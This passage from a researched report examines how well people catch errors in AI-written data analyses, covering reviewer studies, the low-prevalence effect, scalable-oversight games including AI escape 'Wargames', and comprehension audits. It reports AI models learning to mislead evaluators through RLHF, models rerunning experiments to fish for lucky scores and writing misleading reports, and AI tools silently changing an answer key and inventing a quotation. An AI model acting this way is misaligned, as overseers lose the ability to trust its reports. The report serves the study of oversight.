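| Non-experts alone | 64 | The finished analysis, including code and explanation |
| Non-experts with small tables | 64 | The same, plus a choice between outputs, as in APEL |
| Non-experts with linked steps | 64 | The same, plus the steps behind each figure, with no errors marked |
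| Non-experts with an AI critic | 64 | The same, plus objections and the evidence for them |
| Data scientists | 30 | All of the above |
| Models alone | – | The original model and the critic each accept or reject all 80 analyses |

The last row shows whether people add anything. If the critic alone catches more errors than people who use it, with no more false alarms, the human reviewers are making the results worse. The deference baseline needs no extra group. It is 50% for this mix of analyses, and researchers can recalculate it for the model's ordinary error rate.

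The data scientists' performance would be the upper bound, so they must not be the people who wrote the answer key. They also need to know what each analysis is for. A commenter on Cotra's post compared the non-expert and the model to a business owner and a lawyer drafting a contract. The right expert there is a business owner who also knows the law, because someone who is only a lawyer doesn't know what the owner wants. Likewise, a data scientist who doesn't know why a manager asked about returned items might approve the wrong count.

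Researchers should first give all candidates for the non-expert groups a short test on other data, then exclude skilled analysts before assigning the rest at random, because removing them afterwards biases the sample. Participants should practice on separate tasks, as Bowman and colleagues planned for later work, and should not be shown any answers during the main test.

The researchers would report catch and false alarm rates for each group. If non-experts caught 40% of errors alone and 55% with a critic, and data scientists caught 80%, the critic would have closed 15 points of the 40-point gap, or 38%. That would be an improvement only if the false alarm rate had not risen too much.

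In a second round, a stronger model would answer the same questions, and new reviewers would use the same forms of help. To also meet the strict definition, researchers could train separate copies of the model on the non-experts' decisions and the data scientists' decisions, then compare the copies on new questions. This would probably require more than the few hundred judgements from each group.

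### How many reviewers it needs

The figure of 64 people comes from asking how many judgements it takes to detect a rise in catch rate from 40% to 55%. For one comparison, with a two-sided test at the 5% level and an 80% chance of detecting a real rise of that size, the usual approximation is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.40 × 0.60 + 0.55 × 0.45) / 0.15² ≈ 170

This is the number of judgements of wrong analyses in each group, assuming that all judgements are independent. Two adjustments raise it:

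- **Three comparisons:** testing each form of help against no help gives three chances of a false positive. Dividing the 5% level by three replaces 1.96 with 2.39 and raises *n* to about 227.
- **Several judgements per person:** a careful reviewer is likely to do well on all five wrong analyses. If the correlation between one person's judgements is 0.1, the required number grows by a factor of 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.4, to about 318.

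If each person judges five wrong analyses, each group needs 64 people to produce 318 judgements. The correlation is a guess, and if it were 0.2, each group would need 82 people. At the original, lower correlation, a study with only one form of help would need about 48 people in each of its two groups.

Law and colleagues recruited 30 people per condition after calculating that this was enough to detect a medium-sized difference in average ratings. According to standard tables, a study with three groups needs just over 50 per group. The differences they found were so large that the shortfall hardly mattered, but help that doesn't mark the errors will probably have a smaller effect.

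The calculation treats the 40 wrong analyses as fixed. Catch rates can differ greatly from one error to another, so each analysis should appear equally often in every group. Even then, the result may not hold for a different set of errors. The false-alarm rate would also remain uncertain. If it were about 20%, the difference between two groups would have a margin of error of roughly 8 points, enough to hide a meaningful increase.

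A group that sees errors at a realistic rate would have to be much larger. If only one analysis in ten were wrong, each person would judge a single wrong analysis, and reaching the same precision would take about 227 people instead of 64. A smaller group that sees errors at this rate and works without help could at least reveal a large drop in vigilance.

Reviewers' time is fairly cheap. If each reviewer takes two hours to check ten analyses, the 256 non-experts would cost about $10,000 at $20 an hour, the minimum rate for Bowman and colleagues' participants, though experienced managers would expect more. Finding the errors is likely to cost much more. A model that is wrong 20% of the time yields 40 errors from 200 analyses, but one that is wrong 5% of the time needs 800 analyses to yield as many. If two data scientists each checked all 800, at half an hour per check, they would spend a total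 of 800 hours on the stronger model's answers before the reviewers could begin.

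## Carrying the results over to more capable models

A catch rate measures how often particular reviewers caught a particular model's errors. It carries over to stronger models only if reviewers stay alert as errors become rarer, the remaining errors are no harder to see, and the work is of the same kind. The data-analysis studies tested unintentional mistakes, so their results do not show how reviewers would do against a model that was trying to mislead them.

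### When errors become rare

Suppose reviewers catch 40% of wrong analyses and reject 10% of correct ones. These rates are similar to those in *EduPanel* (2026), a test of an AI system that grades teaching videos, where experts caught 44% of the errors planted in the system's ratings and objected to 10% of the correct ratings. The table shows what happens to 1,000 analyses if the model improves and both rates stay the same.

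| Model's accuracy | Wrong analyses | Caught | Missed | Correct analyses rejected | Share of rejections that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 200 | 80 | 120 | 80 | 50% |
| 95% | 50 | 20 | 30 | 95 | 17% |
| 99% | 10 | 4 | 6 | 99 | 4% |

If *w* is the share of wrong analyses, *c* the catch rate and *f* the false alarm rate, the last column is *wc* / (*wc* + (1 − *w*)*f*). With the most accurate model, about 96 of every 100 rejections are mistaken. A data team that had to investigate the rejections would probably soon stop taking them seriously. For half of the rejections to be right, reviewers would have to lower their false alarm rate from 10% to 0.4%.

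This is less alarming than it looks, because the number of missed errors falls from 120 to 6. Even if reviewers caught nothing, the 99% accurate model would let only 10 errors through. In ordinary use, a better model can therefore help more than better reviewing, provided its remaining errors are no more harmful. Although most rejections are wrong at these rates, they are still a reasonable way to choose what to check next. A data scientist who checks only the 103 rejected analyses will find an error in about one in 26, compared with one in 100 if they pick analyses at random.

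The table is optimistic in another way, because people tend to miss more errors when errors are rare. Visual-search researchers call this the low-prevalence effect. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* compared clinicians' readings of mammograms when 50% of cases had cancer and when only 1% did. At 1%, they missed cancers that readers found at 50%. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites an artificial baggage-screening task in which the same drop in prevalence made people miss four times as many targets. Trained radiologists and airport security staff show the effect too, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes it as stubborn.

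Reviewers who already miss 60% of errors can't miss four times as many, but their catch rate could well fall by half. False alarms would probably fall too, because people become more reluctant to object. If the catch rate fell to 20% and the false alarm rate to 3%, reviewers would be right in 6% of their rejections instead of 4%, but they would miss 8 of the 10 errors.

Reading an analysis takes minutes and some reasoning, whereas a baggage screener looks for known objects in a few seconds. The effect may therefore differ in size when people review analyses, but it probably runs in the same direction, which supports the earlier worry about experiments in which half of the analyses are wrong.

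### Whether the errors become harder to see

Developers commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards the answers that people, or a model imitating people, rate highly. If raters can't tell a wrong answer from a right one, this training may reward answers that only look right.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with two small models of the time. One answered questions about long stories and argued for its answers, and the other wrote programs. Human evaluators judged each model's work from before and after the training. Thirty-five people judged the story answers, with three minutes per question. Ten students who knew Python judged the programs, with ten minutes per program, and could run their own tests.

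| Task | What the training rewarded | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | Arguments like those that earlier judges had believed | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories | Answers like those that chatbot users had preferred | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | Passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training made the models hardly any better at the tasks. In this report's terms, the evaluators' catch rate fell from 59% to 35%, from 53% to 30% and from 70% to 52%. The evaluators tried as hard as before, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, but the errors had changed. Arguments for wrong answers became more consistent and used better-fabricated evidence. Wrong programs became harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote, while the untrained model's wrong programs typically failed the first test.

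Other researchers widely cited this as a natural example of the problem, but later work has cast doubt on the story results. In an ICLR blog post, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the original code and found that it cut the stories so short that about 86–88% of the questions became unanswerable. The reward model was not given the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding good but could not check whether it was true.

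Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the two story experiments with a newer model, the full stories and some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the model no longer earned higher rewards by giving worse answers. When they cut text from the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy barely improved, but the rewards again did not rise at the expense of accuracy. The original result therefore seems to depend on details of the setup beyond the missing text. They did not repeat the part with human evaluators, and they accept that training for approval can teach models to mislead people.

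A longer version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues, who argue that many companies cut long texts during training and that a reward model without the story represents a person with no time to read it. The second argument is somewhat persuasive, since such a person is much like a manager who approves an analysis without opening the data. But it makes the result a finding about careless supervision, whereas the original paper presented it as a finding about standard practice.

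The programming result has held up better, and it is closer to data analysis. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the programming problems and limited the length of the solutions, which may have encouraged dense programs. The critics would still be surprised if this explained most of the effect. Training rewarded the model for passing the kind of simple tests its evaluators liked to write, and it became good at passing them. An analysis tool trained on the approval of people who only rerun the supplied example could similarly become good at passing that check.

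Developers can partly remedy this by rewarding correctness instead, when they can compute the right answer. When Wen and colleagues did so, the trained model's wrong answers misled evaluators far less often. Developers can train models this way for much of data analysis, so errors there may become less misleading than errors in work that only people can judge.

Errors may become harder to spot even without any pressure to please. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models check one another's answers to about 4,400 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. The checkers caught a smaller share of the errors in stronger models' answers, while their false alarm rate fell only slightly. Problem difficulty does not seem to be the reason, because the catch rate had no clear relation to it. Nobody has run the same comparison with people reviewing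 data analyses, but this study is still the most direct evidence that a catch rate measured on one model will be too high for a better one.

### As the gap widens

None of this shows how quickly oversight should weaken as a model pulls ahead of its overseer. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, propose a way to estimate it. They treat oversight as a game between an overseer and a stronger AI system that tries to get past it, and rate both players with Elo scores, the system used in chess. If the overseer's score in the game is *E*_G and the other player's is *E*_H, the overseer wins with probability

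*p* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*E*_H − *E*_G)/400))

Equal scores give 50%. An overseer who is 400 points behind wins one game in eleven, or about 9%.

Engels and colleagues distinguish skill at one game from general ability, which they measure with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. They assume that a player below some level of general ability can't play at all, so small improvements below that level don't raise its skill at the game. Above that level, skill rises in a straight line with general ability until the player has nothing left to learn. The slopes can differ between the two sides, and they largely determine whether oversight gets easier or harder as models improve.

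They fitted these lines to four games between language models:

| Game | The overseer's task | How skill changes with general ability | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the one hostile player in a group | Rises on both sides, faster for the overseers | 13.5% |
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | Rises for the judge, flat for the debaters | 51.7% |
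| Backdoor Code | Spot a fault hidden in a program | Rises on both sides, much faster for the side hiding faults | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a fictional AI system from escaping | Rises for the overseer, mostly flat for the other side | 9.4% |

A judge who guesses at random wins half the time in debate, so the debate figure is less reassuring than it looks beside the others. In Wargames, the overseer starts so far behind that a good slope isn't enough.

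The estimates allow for a chain of overseers, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Suppose an overseer and a system 400 points above it are evenly matched in some game, and both slopes are 1. A single step succeeds half the time. With two steps of 200 points, each succeeds 76% of the time, and both succeed 58% of the time. Splitting the gap into three steps lowers the overall success rate to 56%, because each added step is another chance to fail. The success rates in the table use the best number of steps for each game.

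These results have several limitations. The models were playing roles the researchers assigned, and people's votes are an imperfect measure of ability. The estimates for chains are calculated from single games rather than measured in experiments. In Backdoor Code, the slope was steep mostly because stronger models were more likely to write faults that worked. They were no better at getting a working fault past the overseer.

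For human reviewers, the most useful part of the model is its slope. A manager doesn't gain skill each time a company releases a new AI model, so only the AI's skill can change. A 40% catch rate can be treated as the reviewer's chance of winning such a game. If a new AI model's wrong analyses are 100 points more convincing, the formula lowers the catch rate to 27%, and if they are 400 points more convincing, to 6%. If they are no more convincing, as with the debaters, the rate stays at 40%. Studying a single AI model can't show which of these cases holds, so the experiment proposed earlier needs its second round with a stronger one.

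### Work without an answer key

Scored tests also favour questions with clear answers. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) distinguish crisp tasks, where experts reliably agree on what is correct, from fuzzy tasks, where they may not. Some fuzzy tasks, such as saying whether a photograph contains a bus, are easy to supervise. The researchers are concerned about fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong.

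How many products in an online retailer's orders were returned is a question with a definite answer, once someone has defined what counts as a product. Whether the returns point to a quality problem is more a matter of judgment, and whether the company should drop a supplier is even more so. Experimenters measure catch rates almost entirely on the first kind of question, because they need a correct answer to score against.

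Bowkis and colleagues consider a plan in which AI agents take over research on AI safety and help people judge whether the next system is safe to deploy. They argue that even without sabotage, this research could lead to a confident but wrong conclusion. Human research has errors too, but they give several reasons why errors in research done by AI may be harder for people to catch. Training AI systems on human approval removes the mistakes that people notice and leaves the others. The systems may also make mistakes that no person would, which reviewers don't know to look for. And people may be unable to follow some of the arguments.

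The most important reason for data analysis is that analyses may share the same mistake. Suppose ten AI analyses all support launching a product, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. But if they all use a customer table that has a 5% chance of counting some households twice, and double counting would make every result wrong, that chance is at least 5%. A catch rate doesn't measure this risk, because it describes how people judge analyses one at a time.

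In most fields, later events expose such mistakes. A sales forecast can be checked against actual sales within weeks, and a retailer that misreads its returns data will eventually see more returns. Bowkis and colleagues accept that science has progressed largely in this way, despite much poor judgement, but they worry that a mistaken decision to deploy a dangerous system could do its damage before anyone could correct it. A manager's decision about a supplier is usually much easier to reverse, so the argument applies less strongly to ordinary business analysis than to the safety research it was written for.

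They do see a use for tests like the ones described here. To study how people might supervise fuzzy work, they suggest tasks that are easy for an expert to judge but hard for a non-expert (the sandwiching design). They also suggest using research projects that are finished, so the outcome is known, but too recent for the model to have learned about. Either would bring experiments closer to the real problem. But whether results from a test task carry over to the real one remains a matter of judgement, because nobody can score the real one.

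### When AI systems report their own experiments

AI-run research is the nearest real case, because its reports are data analyses. They typically compare a new method with an old one and claim that the difference matters. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), published in October by the research group Epoch AI, describes a test of such research. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a better way of training language models. The standard for comparison was a recent method by human researchers, which neither model had seen.

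Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain after an adjustment for slower training, or 35% on a more generous reading. Fable's method did not help. Both write-ups nevertheless implied success. When progress stalled, the models had repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. In its working notes, Fable described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). Its write-up mentioned them only in passing and only for some of the measures, and Sol's did not mention them.

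Suppose a useless method's scores vary randomly from run to run with a standard deviation of one point. The best of ten runs will on average be about 1.5 points above the method's true score. A reader who sees only that score cannot tell that it is due to luck, whatever their training.

Both write-ups also described in detail methods that did little, and they barely acknowledged the earlier work they drew on. Owen and Bye point out that none of this was directly untrue. They found these problems by examining the models' code and records, and concluded that a person would have to check every result carefully. Newer models, which had probably seen the human method in training, did better but had similar habits. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding that method, and did not mention having done so.

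These results cover one task and a handful of models, and they provide no catch rate because the researchers were not being tested. They show that strong models still produce misleading analyses, and that the evidence of a problem may lie outside the report. A smaller example comes from *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), a study of confident errors in language models. The AI tools that helped with its analysis changed an answer key without reporting the change, made up a summary of a code review and invented a quotation. Manual checks caught all three.

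A reader who knows what to ask needs little technical skill to expose the repeated runs. Any manager could ask an analyst, "How many times did you run this, and which run is this number from?" Getting a trustworthy answer is harder, because it requires a record that the model did not write for the reader's benefit. Of the 24 automated research systems examined in *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), 83% released their code, but only 38% released the random seeds (the numbers that fix a program's random choices) or the logs that others need to reproduce a run.

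### Comprehension audits

If someone has to check every result, an organisation needs people who still understand the work. In October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues proposed comprehension audits to test whether AI companies have such people. An independent auditor picks a piece of research, such as an experiment and its conclusions, and studies its code and records. The auditor then calls in the people responsible at short notice and questions them for up to about 90 minutes, much as examiners question a doctoral student. The people being questioned may use AI tools to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or compose answers.

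Each aspect of the work needs at least one person who can show that they understand it well enough. The standard is highest for the design, the behaviour of the code and the team's process. Good familiarity is enough for the findings and the analysis of results. Nobody has to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, since researchers often don't know. The auditor gives a pass, a conditional pass or a fail. After a fail, the company would hold back any release that depends on the work until the team had filled the gaps in its understanding.

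The audits cover only a sample of the company's projects, so the chance of detecting a failure depends on how many audits there are. If a share *p* of all projects would fail, the chance that *n* random audits include at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. A 99% chance requires 17 audits if a quarter of projects would fail, and 90 if one in twenty would. These figures assume that the auditor recognises every failure. If the auditor recognised only 40% of failures, detecting one with the same 99% chance would require 44 audits instead of 17 when a quarter of projects would fail.

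Auditors could also decide where to look by tracking signs of attention, such as how long people spend inspecting AI output and how often they question it. Bodkin and colleagues measured one such sign in open-source AI projects, the number of comments human reviewers write per thousand lines of code. By June 2026, code with signs of AI use received comments at 36% of the early 2024 rate for all code, and other code at 46%. Fewer comments per line may partly reflect longer code, and Bodkin and colleagues treat the measure only as a reason to investigate.

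An audit would measure whether people can explain their work, but people who can explain it may still miss its flaws. Ma and colleagues' experts, for example, explained their notebooks fairly well, but most of those who trained a model missed its label leakage. Auditors could narrow this gap by asking about specific weaknesses. If an auditor had asked Sol's supervisors how many runs were behind its best score, they would have had to know about the repeats or admit that they didn't.

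The proposal has other weaknesses, most of which Bodkin and colleagues discuss. Staff could cram for an audit, companies could put pressure on auditors they pay, and competition could gradually lower the standard. No company has tried the audits yet, so nobody knows whether two auditors would give the same grade. The audits are also meant for experts. A manager who can't read code would fail the section on what the code does, however well they used small tables or an AI critic. Audits could keep experts from losing their understanding of the work, but they offer little to non-experts.

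### Why checking might keep up

Oversight may hold up better than all this suggests, because checking an answer is often easier than producing it. Finding the prime factors of a large number can take enormous effort, but multiplying them to confirm the answer is trivial. Data analysis has many checks of this sort. Reviewers can confirm that regional sales add up to the national total, or test a forecast against weeks of data that the model wasn't given. These checks work no matter how clever the analysis was, so a stronger model doesn't make them harder to perform.

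However, these checks can miss flaws they don't test for. A model with label leakage can predict new data very well, because the same rule generated the new labels. To confirm that an analysis has left out nothing important, a reviewer has to know what might matter, and that knowledge is most of the skill needed to do the analysis. Zhou, Xu and colleagues' study of AI checkers suggests that the advantage of checking depends on how hard the problem is. On easy problems, weak checkers did about as well as strong ones. On problems of medium difficulty, checkers that were better at solving the problems were also better at checking them. On the hardest problems, checkers below a certain level of ability gained little from being somewhat stronger.

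In the same study, when GPT-4o filtered out answers that it judged wrong, the gap between a smaller and a larger version of Google's Gemma 2 model shrank by 76%, partly because the smaller model's errors were easier to spot. An organisation might prefer a model whose mistakes its people can see. If one model is 90% accurate and reviewers catch 60% of its errors, 40 errors in 1,000 analyses get through. The same number get through if a model is 95% accurate but reviewers catch only 20% of its errors. With the first model, people have more rejected work to redo, but they learn much more about where it fails.

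Better models should also improve the help that reviewers receive. APEL, for example, could not succeed when none of the model's candidate queries was correct, which would happen less often with a stronger model. AI critics should improve too. In three of the four oversight games, the overseer's skill rose faster with general ability than the other side's did. A manager whose critic improves with each release would therefore also improve, whereas the earlier calculation treated the manager as a fixed opponent. Recchia and colleagues also cite several examples in which small, specialised AI checkers improved the work of a much stronger model, so a critic does not have to match the model it checks. Reviewers benefit only if they use the help well, and in the largest recent study people corrected fewer of the model's errors with help than without it.

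Some systems avoid that difficulty by having a program check the answers. Ding and colleagues note that the clearest successes of AI research have paired a model that proposes answers with an automatic test for accepting or rejecting them. FunSearch, for example, found new mathematical results by running each program that a language model suggested and scoring its output. In formal mathematics, a proof checker accepts a proof only if every step follows. Similarly, a company can have its data team write tests that every routine analysis must pass. Anyone can then run those tests, and the reviewer has to judge only what they don't settle.

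Organisations can also use more than one reviewer. If two people each catch 40% of errors, wrongly flag 10% of correct analyses and make their mistakes independently, rejecting every analysis that either of them flags raises the catch rate to 64% and the false alarm rate to 19%. Rejecting only those that both flag lowers them to 16% and 1%. Real reviewers' judgements will overlap more than this, because some errors are hard for everyone to spot.

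Evidence from visual search is mixed on whether a second person helps when errors are rare. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier series of seven attempted remedies, including having two people search together. The only one that worked was mixing in short periods when targets were common and telling people how they had done, but it also increased false alarms. An organisation could copy this by slipping known errors into the review queue. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting extra cases in this way led to no more cancers being detected than having two readers. But inserted errors also let the organisation measure its current catch rate and notice a decline it would otherwise miss.

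Repeating the analysis may be the easiest safeguard. Repetition is sound when someone other than the model fixes the number of runs beforehand and counts all of them. It misled readers in Epoch AI's test because the models chose which runs to report. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming*, for example, scores AI-written improvements to a training program by running each solution 200 times. If single runs vary by one point, the average of 200 varies by only about 0.07 points.

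For an ordinary analysis, a second AI system can redo the work from the raw data, and the reviewer only has to check whether the two answers match. Suppose both systems are 99% accurate and share half of their errors. They will disagree on about 1% of analyses, and the first system will be wrong in half of those cases. Comparing answers therefore catches half of the first system's errors with a false alarm rate of about 0.5%, far better than the human reviewers in the first table. The comparison works best when the question has a single right answer, because defensible analyses of other questions often reach different results.
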